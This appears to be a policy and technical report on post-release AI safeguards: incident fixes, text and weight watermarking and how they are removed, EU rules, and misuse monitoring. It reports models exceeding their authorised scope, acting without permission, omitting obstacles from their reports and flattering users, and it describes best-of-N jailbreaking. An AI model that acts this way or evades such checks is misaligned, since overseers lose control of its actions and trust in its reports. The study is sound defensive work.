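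X had also failed to assess the risk beforehand. EU law requires it to assess its platform's risks each year, but according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), none of its three reports considered Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

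Vergnolle argues that xAI removed Grok's guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. That motive is hard to prove from outside, but xAI did have a quicker option. In July 2025 it had suspended Grok's public replies within a day. It could have switched off photo editing in the same way, on every version of Grok, until it had a working fix. Users would have temporarily lost the harmless uses too.

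### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI caught a fault before release because it was already measuring the behaviour. After the incident involving Hugging Face, the company had built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when tested without its usual production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

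OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The model was less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions honestly. It would go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the release, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026).

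Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding laziness. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to update a database, but the agent lacks the password. A lazy agent gives up, while an overly persistent one might search the user's other files for a password and use it without asking. A developer that measured only the number of finished tasks would prefer the persistent one. The GPT-4o update had a similar problem because the measures OpenAI relied on rewarded a model for pleasing people.

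OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode to let deception block a launch, and it kept that promise when it cancelled GPT-6.1. But the underlying problem remained in the next release, GPT-6.2, which still tended to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

### Do developers correct hosted faults within days?

Developers can reply that even when they miss a fault, they correct it quickly. During the July 2025 incident, xAI said that X's millions of users allowed it to "quickly identify and update the model". Judging by the dates, developers quickly corrected two of the three faults that reached the public.

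| Fault | Start | First restriction or repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April: changed system prompt | OpenAI restored the previous version, starting on 28 April and taking about 24 hours. |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 7 July 2025 | 8 July: deleted posts, a block on hate speech and suspended replies | xAI removed the old instructions. |
| Grok's sexualised images | 25 December 2025 or earlier | 9 January 2026: subscription requirement for some image tools | Reporters could still make sexualised images on 28 January, at least 34 days after the start. |

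Even the quick fixes came after many people had used the faulty version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the flattery update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Restoring the old model could not undo what those users had already done on the faulty version's advice. Each day of delay in fixing Grok's image generation also did serious harm. Engadget reports that Grok generated more than 23,000 sexualised images of children over 11 days, or about 2,100 a day.

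Response time also depends on what counts as a fix. xAI took about 15 days to respond to the image problem, measured to its first announced change. A fairer measure is the time until outsiders can no longer reproduce the fault, and Reuters could still reproduce it 19 days after that change. Its reporters used only 98 prompts. xAI could have run a similar check on the public account, the chat tab, the app and the website before announcing each restriction.

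## Can a hosted model be made to mark its output after launch?

A developer can add a watermark to a hosted model's text without retraining the model, because the mark comes from the way the server selects each word. Anthropic did this in 2026 for several models that people were already using. Detecting the mark is harder than adding it, since detectors often miss it in short passages and changing a quarter of the words can remove most of it. Text that people copied before the developer added the watermark stays unmarked.

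### Replacing chance with a secret key

A model often has several good options for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number settles the choice. (The model really draws tokens rather than whole words, but the principle is the same.)

With a watermark, the number still looks random, but the server calculates it from a secret key and the last few words, using a hash function that turns any input into a number with no visible pattern. The same key and words always give the same number, so someone with the key can later redo the calculation at each word of a text and check whether the choices fit the key more often than they would by chance. Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

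The easiest version to test uses a "green list". At each position, the key and the preceding words determine which part of the vocabulary is green, and the server slightly raises the scores of the green words before drawing the next word. According to TianPan.co (2026), an engineering blog, a large increase makes the mark easier to detect and harder to remove but leads the model to choose unnatural words, while a small one preserves quality but makes detection unreliable in short passages.

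A detector with the key works out the green list at each position, counts the green words and calculates

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

where T is the number of words, G is the number of green ones and g is the share that would be green by chance. The top line is the surplus of green words. The bottom line is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies by luck.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each position (g = 0.5), and 60% of the words in a marked text are green.

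| Passage | Green words expected by chance | Green words found | z | Chance that unmarked text scores this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 100 | 120 | 2.8 | roughly 1 in 400 |
| 400 words | 200 | 240 | 4.0 | roughly 1 in 30,000 |
| 200 words, a quarter of them replaced | 100 | about 105 | 0.7 | about 1 in 4 |

Longer passages are easier to identify because the surplus grows in proportion to the length, while random variation grows only with the square root of the length. Doubling the length therefore multiplies z by about 1.4.

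The last row assumes that an editor replaces a quarter of the words, scattered through the text, and that each mark depends on a word and the four before it. A mark survives only if all five words are unchanged, which happens about 24% of the time (0.75 to the fifth power). Where marks are lost, the share of green words falls back to half. If the detector flags texts with a z of at least 2.33, which gives 1% false positives, an unedited text reaches that threshold at about 140 words on average, and the edited text at about 2,400.

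The location of the changes also matters. Replacing one block of 50 words out of 200 leaves 146 marks intact, and z falls only to about 2.1. Rewriting the opening paragraph therefore does much less damage than changing a few words in every sentence. All these figures are illustrative and do not describe any company's actual scheme.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Instead of raising the scores of some words, SynthID-Text holds a tournament between candidates. With three rounds, it works like this:

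1. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word as usual. The server draws eight candidates using those probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times.
2. The key and the preceding words give every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round. These scores have nothing to do with how well the word fits.
3. The server sorts the eight candidates into four pairs. In each pair, the word with the higher first-round score goes through, and a tie is settled at random.
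4. The server pairs the four winners and compares their second-round scores, then compares the last two words using their third-round scores. The winner becomes the next word of the answer.

The detector checks a text by recalculating the scores of every word and averaging them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. The detector needs the key but not the language model, so it takes little compute to run.

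In a single round with two equally likely words, this leaves a trace without favouring either word overall. Suppose "overcast" has a score of 1 and "grey" has a score of 0. "Overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its chance of being chosen rises from 50% to 75%. After different preceding words, the scores are just as likely to be the other way round, so over many sentences each word still appears half the time. But the chosen word has a score of 1 in 62.5% of cases, including those where both words have the same score, compared with 50% in unmarked text.

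If one word has a 99% probability, the same calculation gives only 50.5%. This is why factual passages and code carry a weaker mark. In Anthropic's example, the word after "Isaac Newton's *Principia*" has to be "Mathematica". In code, the watermark acts mostly on arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments.

Extra rounds give the detector more scores to average for each word. A tournament with 30 rounds would need more than a billion candidates, so the software instead calculates each word's chance of winning directly and makes one draw.

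### Why this works on old models

Both the green list and the tournament start after the model has calculated its scores, so the developer only has to change the program that draws the word. The same program can be used for every snapshot on the developer's servers, so customers who have pinned an old snapshot get the watermark too. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), Claude's watermark adds no delay and does not change the price.

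The developer still has to install the new program everywhere the model runs, including on its cloud partners' servers, and check that the answers are as good as before. It also has to build a detector and protect the key. Anyone who stole the key could write text that appears to come from the model, or edit real output until the mark disappeared. The developer could switch to a new key, but text marked with the old one would remain in circulation.

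The basic idea dates from 2022, so engineering was probably not the main reason developers took so long to watermark text. A company that marks its text while its rivals don't gives some customers a reason to leave. Anthropic and OpenAI both present their text watermarks as a response to EU law.

### The EU deadline

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to add machine-readable marks to the audio, images, video and text their AI systems generate. The rule applied to new systems from 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two. The rule exempts tools that help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied.

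The law doesn't specify a marking technique, but requires one that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code by independent experts Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, fills in the details. It calls for two kinds of mark on images, audio and video, but only a watermark on plain text, which cannot carry metadata. Companies that sign must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. They must also provide a detector.

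Nearly 200 organisations signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026). The European Commission has assessed the Code as adequate, so signatories have a fairly predictable way to show that they comply. A company that uses other methods must show that those methods are adequate, and national authorities may judge them separately, PPC Land reports.

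The transition period gave developers four months to retrofit existing models. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would add watermarks to its older models over the coming months. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. The oldest was Claude Opus 3, from 2024. The list also included Claude Fable 5, which launched in June 2026 without the watermark. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users cannot turn it off.

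For six of the older models, Anthropic warns that text may not reliably carry the mark if the customer changes the temperature or two other sampling settings, top_p and top_k, which limit the choice to the most likely words. Anthropic does not give a reason, but a lower temperature leaves fewer close choices between words. In the earlier example of two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the more likely one almost certain. In a one-round tournament, the share of chosen tokens with a score of 1 would fall from 55.3% to 50.9%, close to the share in unmarked text. This does not explain why the warning covers only some models.

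### OpenAI's more cautious approach

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. The company calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. It said it would start marking ChatGPT and Codex text within weeks for eligible users in the EU, but not elsewhere. API customers anywhere can turn on the watermark for some models, but it is off by default.

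OpenAI also published detection rates. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, with a target of 1% false positives, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which allows less freedom in choosing words. When a quarter of the words changed, detection fell to 17%.

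The simple green list behaves similarly. At a 1% false positive rate, it would catch about 70% of the 200-word passages in the earlier example and 96% of the 400-word ones. After the scattered edits, it would catch about 5% of the 200-word passages. OpenAI's detection losses are therefore roughly as expected for a mark that depends on several neighbouring words, and are not a sign of an unusually weak design. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but did not publish the figures for that comparison.

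These results also show that the Code's 200-token threshold guarantees little. At that length OpenAI's detector misses one unedited passage in five, and people with something to hide are the most likely to edit the text. If they use the API, they can leave the watermark off instead. Anthropic's approach covers more text, but neither of its explanations of the watermark gives a detection rate, so it is unclear whether Claude's watermark survives editing any better.

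It is also unclear how far OpenAI had got with its watermark by the December deadline. Hamamoto (2026), in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, could not confirm on 6 November that it had reached ChatGPT users.

### Google's unclear answer

Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* calls Anthropic the first major lab to implement the EU's rule for text. But Google had the technology earlier, having extended SynthID to text in May 2024, according to PPC Land's history of the system. Google signed the Code on 24 July 2026, as Massin (2026) announced in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

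Google's customers still had trouble finding out whether their text was marked. The maker of a small game asked about this in a thread on the company's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, because EU law required the game's AI-generated text to carry a mark. The developer had found no provenance metadata in a response from the API, which doesn't rule out a watermark in the words themselves. A Google representative replied that the API's text had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one, but later corrected this and said the text did carry SynthID.

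Google would not say when it started marking each model's text, so outsiders can't tell how much of this was a retrofit. According to a later reply in the thread, Google would send requests for an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to a newer one from 1 December, the day before the deadline. Google did not link that change to the marking rule, but replacing an old model is another way to avoid retrofitting it.

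| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where text carries a mark** | Output of 19 listed models, worldwide | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users, under an announced rollout | Gemini API and AI Studio, according to Google staff |
| **Choice for API customers** | None | Off unless the customer turns it on | No setting needed |
| **Published detection rate** | None in its explanations of the watermark | About 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, before editing | None in the staff replies |
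| **Who can test text** | Approved organisations and some business customers | Approved researchers and expert organisations | No public tool for text from hosted Gemini models |

By signing the Code, Meta and Mistral AI also promised to mark their output, but a signature doesn't show whether a company has finished the work.

### Images and other files

Images are easier to retrofit because the developer can mark the finished file. The first kind of mark is provenance metadata, a record attached to the file, usually in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) format. The server records that an AI system made or edited the image and signs the record with a private key. Other software can then check the signature, and the check fails if the signed content has been changed.

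OpenAI notes that metadata may disappear when someone uploads a file, resizes it or takes a screenshot. In May 2026, the company therefore added SynthID's image watermark, an invisible pattern in the pixels, to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. The pattern stays with a screenshot because the screenshot copies the pixels, but compression, cropping or other edits can damage it.

Anthropic attaches signed metadata to PNG and JPEG files that Claude produces. Its explanation of these marks does not mention a second, invisible layer for images, although the Code generally requires one.

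The public can check these marks much more easily than marks in text. Gemini, Google Search and Chrome can check for SynthID in images, video and audio, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. OpenAI has a public page for checking images and audio, and Anthropic has a free tool that reads Claude's metadata.

### What a detected mark shows

A watermark in a text shows that a particular company's model probably chose some of the words, but not who had the ideas or whether the text is true. If someone writes an article in Polish and asks Claude to translate it, the English version carries a full watermark, because Claude chose every word.

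Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format a press release could add an AI signature to it. The warning is right about translation but probably too strong for light corrections. When Claude repeats a person's sentence with one comma changed, almost every word is certain in advance, so few word choices are left to carry the watermark. A file's metadata, however, can label it as processed by Claude even if Claude only converted it.

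Failing to detect a mark shows even less about a text's origin. The text may be too short or too heavily edited for the mark to be detected, or it may have been generated before the developer started marking. It may also come from another company's model, since each detector recognises only marks made with its own key. Checking a text with several companies' detectors raises the risk of a false positive. Five detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, would together wrongly flag about 5% of human writing if their errors were independent.

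A developer could identify older text by comparing it with stored copies of the model's answers. The Code allows this as a supplement to marking but not as a replacement, and it requires companies to limit how long they keep the logs. This method works only if the developer kept the answers, and storing them raises privacy problems.

### Who should be able to check?

Companies restrict their text detectors mainly because the detectors make mistakes. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of 400 tokens each, and ChatGPT wrote 20 of them. By OpenAI's figures for unedited text, the detector would find 19 of the 20 but also flag about 10 students who had written their own essays, so about a third of the accusations would be false. Free access would also help people remove the mark, since they could keep editing until the detector stopped finding it.

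The Code accepts these limits for text, but only until more reliable detectors appear. Until then, regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups must have free access to the existing detectors. Anthropic offers its detector to such organisations and to some businesses that need to check marks on their own Claude output.

Restricting access to the detectors leaves out most readers, even though the rule is meant to help people recognise AI-generated content. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* points out that only the company with the key can run the test, so nobody can confirm the result independently. Restricted access also makes it harder for outsiders to measure how often the detectors are wrong.

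One participant in the Google forum thread, citing the European Commission's guidelines, wrote that companies building on someone else's model may rely on the model's own watermark only if a way to detect it is also available. If so, Gemini's customers may be unable to show that they comply, even when Google has already marked their text. Google said it was developing text support for a detection service but had no release date.

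A developer that adds a watermark must also keep its detector working after retiring that version of the watermark. Under the Code, a replacement detector must recognise content marked under the old system. If a company that built its own detector closes without providing a replacement, it must hand the detector over to the authorities.

### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

ArentFox Schiff says a model should choose the word that best fits the meaning and tone, so any method that uses word choice to carry a signal may sacrifice some accuracy. It calls this the "precision problem". Anthropic answers that the model was already choosing at random between acceptable words, and the watermark changes only where the randomness comes from.

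Whether this answer works depends on the method. Suppose a model gives one word a 99% chance and a poor alternative a 1% chance, and each word is green half the time. A green list that adds 2 to the scores of green words raises the poor word's average chance to about 2.3%. A one-round tournament raises the poor word's chance in some places and lowers it in others, leaving the average at exactly 1%. ArentFox Schiff's objection is therefore a fair criticism of green lists but a much weaker one of the method used for Claude.

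Google DeepMind also served a watermarked version of Gemini to some real users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts have rejected the claim that watermarks degrade AI writing.

The evidence is good for ordinary conversation, but ratings are a crude measure. Users also seemed to like the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw. A small increase in errors on hard technical questions probably wouldn't show up in ratings, although the mathematics of the tournament gives little reason to expect one.

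A loss of variety is more plausible. When a model writes ten slogans using the same key, the key favours the same next words each time the same words come before them. Each slogan may be as good as an unmarked one, but the ten could be more alike than ten unmarked slogans. Comparing ratings of single answers would not reveal this.

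## Can a watermark be built into open weights?

A developer can build a watermark into a model's weights, so that the text it generates carries the mark whatever software the user runs. The developer has to do this before releasing the weights, and users can later weaken the mark without meaning to. It usually survives compression, but further training can remove most of it, and so can averaging the weights with another model's.

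The watermarks on Claude and Gemini are added during sampling, so they would fail on a downloaded model, where the user's own software controls that process. The image generator Stable Diffusion had a similar weakness when its weights became public in August 2022. The official code hid a watermark in each finished image, but the weights did not depend on that step. Users could turn it off by deleting one line of code, and anyone who wrote another program to run the model could leave it out.

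Researchers have since found ways to build the watermark into the weights. The altered weights change the model's scores for possible next tokens, so ordinary sampling produces watermarked text.

### Training a model to imitate its own watermark

Gu and colleagues proposed watermark distillation in 2024, a method that trains a model to reproduce a sampling watermark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In the simpler one, the developer generates text with a sampling watermark and fine-tunes the model on it. In the other, a copy of the original model calculates next-token probabilities, the watermark adjusts them, and the developer trains the new model to produce the adjusted probabilities by itself.

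Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely to come next, and only "overcast" is on the secret green list. A sampling watermark that adds 2 to the scores of green words raises the chance of "overcast" from 50% to 88%. After successful distillation, the model gives "overcast" a chance of about 88% without anything being added to its scores. The detector still counts green words, as it would for a hosted model.

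Distilling a watermark into the weights makes the writing somewhat worse, though mostly because of the green list rather than the distillation. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity, which is higher when another language model finds the text harder to predict. For English text from Llama 3.1 8B, distillation raised perplexity from 3.81 to 5.39, while applying a green list during sampling instead raised it to 5.65. Distillation also reduced the model's score on a test of school mathematics from 85.0% to 82.5%.

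### GaussMark

GaussMark, which Block and colleagues published in 2025, needs no training. The developer chooses one part of the model and adds a small random number to each weight in it, and these numbers are the secret key.

To check a text, the detector calculates how much a small increase in each altered weight would change the text's probability. It then compares the results with the key:

z = (k · g) / (s × |g|)

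Here k is the list of random numbers, s is their standard deviation, g is the list of effects on the text's log probability, and |g| is the length of g as a vector. The product k · g multiplies each random number by the matching effect and adds the results. It tends to be positive for marked text because the developer's changes made the model more likely to write that text. As with green lists, a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false positive rate. The detector has to run the model, which takes much more computing than counting green words.

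GaussMark can watermark text with little loss of quality. In Scharff and colleagues' test on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose only from 3.81 to 4.06, and the detector found 89% of marked English passages at a 1% false positive rate. But the developer has to choose the right weights and amount of noise for each model. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) got a detection rate of only about 75% with GaussMark on Mistral 7B.

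### OpenStamp

Bakshi and colleagues' method changes only the model's last layer, a grid of numbers that turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each token. They created 254 green lists, each containing a quarter of the vocabulary. The numbers they add to the last layer raise the scores of tokens on some of these lists, and the meaning of the preceding text determines which lists. Because the added numbers are part of the layer, there is no separate step for a user to delete.

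The mark often survives rewording because the choice of list depends on meaning. After another language model paraphrased the text, the detector found 91% of passages from Llama 2 7B and 79% of those from Mistral 7B, at a 1% false positive rate.

The detector compares the probability of each token in the marked model with its probability in the original:

score = average of log(marked probability / original probability)

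A token whose probability rose from 50% to 60% adds 0.18 to the total, and one whose probability fell from 50% to 40% subtracts 0.22. Marked text contains more of the tokens whose probability the changes raised, so its average is higher.

This detector has two drawbacks. The developer must keep the original weights secret and run the detector as a service, because anyone with both sets of weights could work out the changes. The false positive rate also varies with the source of the unmarked text, because the average score does. For example, a threshold that works for news articles might wrongly flag more legal documents.

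OpenStamp made no statistically detectable difference to Llama 2 7B's accuracy on three standard tests. But the watermark raised perplexity by 15% to 21% on three other models, and by 48% on SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. This is worrying for a method meant for open weights, because small models account for most downloads.

### Stable Signature, a method for images

Fernandez and colleagues' *The Stable Signature* (2023) describes a similar approach for image generators. Models like Stable Diffusion first create a compressed version of an image, and a component called the decoder then turns it into pixels. The researchers fine-tuned the decoder so that every image it produced contained the same hidden signature of 48 bits (ones and zeros).

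A separate program reads 48 bits from an image and counts how many match the signature. An unmarked image should match about half of them. If each bit is independent, the chance that an unmarked image matches at least 41 is roughly 1 in 3 million, so a developer can set a strict threshold and still allow for some damage to the image. Fernandez and colleagues identified more than 90% of images cropped to a tenth of their content.

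The mark is much easier to remove from the model than from a finished image. In *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024), Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder until its images no longer carried the mark, with little loss of visual quality. If the developer has already published an unmarked decoder that works with the same model, a user can swap that in instead.

### Ordinary changes by honest users

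People often modify open-weight models for reasons unrelated to watermarks. They may quantize a model, which means storing its weights less precisely so it fits on a smaller computer, or prune it by setting some weights to zero. They also fine-tune models for particular tasks and merge models by combining their weights.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether watermarks survive these changes. They watermarked Llama 2 7B, modified it and generated 100 passages of 200 tokens for each modification. The table gives the share of passages in which the detector found the watermark, at a 5% false positive rate.

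| Change to the marked model | Distilled green list | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantizing to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Merging equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 99% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
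| Fine-tuning all weights on general web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Quantization and pruning barely weaken the mark because both are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the mark. Merging dilutes it. If someone averages a GaussMark model equally with the original, each of the developer's random numbers shrinks by half, and z shrinks by roughly half too. A passage that would have scored 4 now scores about 2, below the threshold for 1% false positives.

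The mathematics results look better than they are, because the researchers tested those models on general text, and marks fade fastest in the subject of the new training. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked Llama 3.1 8B on German instructions, and detection in German text fell from 99% to 14%, at a 1% false positive rate. In English it fell to 35%. A company that adapts a model to German customer service could therefore lose most of the mark in the text it publishes.

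Longer training makes a watermark somewhat more resistant to fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a green-list watermark into GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using either 40 million or about 9 billion tokens. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector found 47% of passages from the model trained on fewer tokens and 63% from the one trained on more, at a 1% false positive rate. Training a large model on that much marked text would be expensive, and fine-tuning would still weaken the watermark.

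### Making a mark survive merges

Merging is common enough to be a serious problem, with more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. Scharff and colleagues made watermarks more durable by simulating merges during training. At each step, they temporarily averaged the marked model with its unmarked original, in random proportions. They measured how well this average reproduced the watermark, then adjusted the marked model so that the average would reproduce it better. Over thousands of steps, the model learned a watermark that still worked after such averaging.

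In a realistic test, they fine-tuned one marked copy on mathematics and another on German, then merged the two with equal weight. With ordinary distillation, the detector found the mark in 35% of English passages, 22% of German ones and 8% of mathematical ones. With merge training, it found the mark in 47%, 70% and 53%. These rates were higher than for either fine-tuned copy alone, so merging restored part of the mark that fine-tuning had damaged.

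The extra training took about 6 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 4 hours on four for ordinary distillation. This is little compute next to training a model. English perplexity rose slightly further, from 5.39 to 5.69. The benefit was smaller on another model, Qwen 2.5 3B. Its detection rate after an equal merge with the unmarked original was 45% with merge training and 27% without.

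However, this method does little to protect the mark from fine-tuning itself. Before any merge, the copy fine-tuned on German had a detection rate of 17% in German text, hardly better than the 14% with ordinary distillation.

### OpenStamp after further training

Bakshi and colleagues first tested whether OpenStamp survives instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers. Many users do this to turn a basic text model into a chatbot. After tuning, the detector still found every marked news passage from Llama 2 7B, but only 70% of its marked answers to instructions. For Mistral 7B, it found 45% of the marked answers.

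Even these figures may be too favourable to OpenStamp. Its mark is in the last layer, and the researchers set up the instruction tuning to leave that layer unchanged. Users who retrain the whole model would probably damage the mark more.

The researchers did include the last layer in a harsher test, which simulated an attempt to erase the watermark by training the model on about 60 million tokens of web text. The training weakened every watermark they tested. OpenStamp remained easier to detect than GaussMark or a distilled green list on both models, so it may be the best choice for a new release, but it is not permanent.

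### Deliberate removal

Getting unmarked text is easier than it appears from these tests, because a user can choose whichever method works best or combine several, for instance by fine-tuning the model and then paraphrasing its answers. The 500 steps of web-text training that cut detection to 35% require no knowledge of the key.

Some marks are even easier to remove. The method that Christ and colleagues named "Unremovable" adds a set of numbers in a place where most popular open-weight models have none. As Gloaguen and colleagues point out, a user can disable the addition, much as Stable Diffusion's users could delete a line of code.

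Bakshi and colleagues tried one attack that failed. They replaced OpenStamp's last layer with random numbers and retrained it on 800 million tokens, but the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 before the attack. This shows that rebuilding the layer from scratch takes a lot of training. It is weaker evidence about attackers in general, who would more sensibly start from the existing layer and gradually remove the watermark through training.

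The simplest way to avoid a watermark is to use a model that never had one. A watermark in open weights is therefore better suited to labelling the output of people who don't mind the label than to tracing propaganda or fraud. Such labelling is still useful, because most users have no reason to remove the watermark. But the watermark has to survive their ordinary fine-tuning, which it often doesn't at present.

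### Can a developer mark a model it has already released?

A developer can build a mark into its next model, but copies that people have already downloaded, and derivatives of them, stay unmarked.

If a developer used GaussMark or OpenStamp to mark a model whose original weights were already public, and then published the marked version, anyone could subtract the old weights from the new ones and recover the secret numbers the developer had added. Bakshi and colleagues therefore say OpenStamp is unsuitable for such models. They did release marked versions of four popular open models, but by their own rule these can only serve as demonstrations.

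A company that hosts an open-weight model can watermark the model's output during sampling, even if someone else released the weights years ago. This covers only text from that company's own service, but it is the only practical way to add a watermark after release, and EU law relies on it.

### What EU rules ask of open-weight developers

The EU's marking rule applies to AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, rather than to models on their own. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a developer that publishes a complete chatbot under an open-source licence must make sure its output is marked. A developer that publishes only the weights under such a licence does not have to, but the Commission encourages it to build in marking where this is feasible and proportionate.

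The EU Code of Practice takes a similar approach. Its first draft, from December 2025, suggested that developers of open-weight models encode marks in the weights. The final version, from June 2026, only encourages model developers to provide watermarking "at the model level" and to offer a detector before release. It also defines model watermarking broadly enough to include marks that software adds while the model is running. A firm requirement would have been hard to meet because fine-tuning badly damages marks in weights.

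The Code also has looser rules for software that developers can't control after release. Companies that sign the Code normally have to prohibit users from deliberately removing provenance metadata. For models and systems under open-source licences, Bontcheva and colleagues consider a note in the documentation enough. If a system runs on the user's own machine and can't keep a key secure, they also relax the rule on protecting the private keys used to sign metadata. Signed metadata from such a system is weaker evidence, since someone who extracts the key could sign false records.

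When a product is built on an unmarked model, the company that offers the product under its own name must mark its output. If a French firm downloads an unmarked Qwen model and sells access to a chatbot based on it, the firm, not Alibaba, must mark the chatbot's text and provide a way to detect the mark. The firm can buy the technology from a specialist, but it remains responsible for the result. If someone instead downloads the weights and runs them at home for private use, there may be no company with a duty to mark the output.

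According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, a company using a model that already carries a watermark may rely on it but must still show that it meets the legal requirements. The developer's test results may not be enough if the company has fine-tuned the model, because a watermark detected in 99% of German passages before fine-tuning may be detected in only 14% afterwards. The company would have to test its modified version, and would probably do better to add its own watermark during sampling.

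## Can misuse be monitored once a model is in use?

Monitoring is technically easy to add to a hosted model, but contracts and privacy law can restrict it. The developer of an open-weight model sees only indirect signs of use, such as download counts, altered copies on public sites and reports of harm.

Monitoring complements the classifiers that block requests in real time. It looks for patterns across stored conversations, so it can find misuse that isn't evident from any single request, though often only after the model has given some help.

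### From a log to a ban

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is about 78% (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). A filter that checks each request separately may miss the one that works, but 300 nearly identical requests are easy to spot in a log. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives detecting such attacks as one reason for storing conversations, along with detecting espionage and extortion campaigns that become visible only across many requests.

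Automated systems scan conversations with Anthropic's strongest models for signs of harm. By default, no employee can read these conversations. If the systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless they have been flagged or the law requires the company to keep them. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

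If reviewers confirm the misuse, the developer can close the account, improve its safeguards and warn the authorities and other companies. Warning other companies is useful because a banned user can move to a competitor. A ban is not always the right response, because some attackers use credentials stolen from a business. Closing that business's account would punish the victim, and cancelling the stolen credentials might be enough.

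A developer can also study broad patterns without anyone reading individual conversations. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and staff see descriptions of the larger groups. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although their individual conversations looked harmless. But leaving out small groups to protect privacy can hide a lone attacker, so these summaries can't replace flagging.

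### What threat reports leave out

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to write malware, according to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

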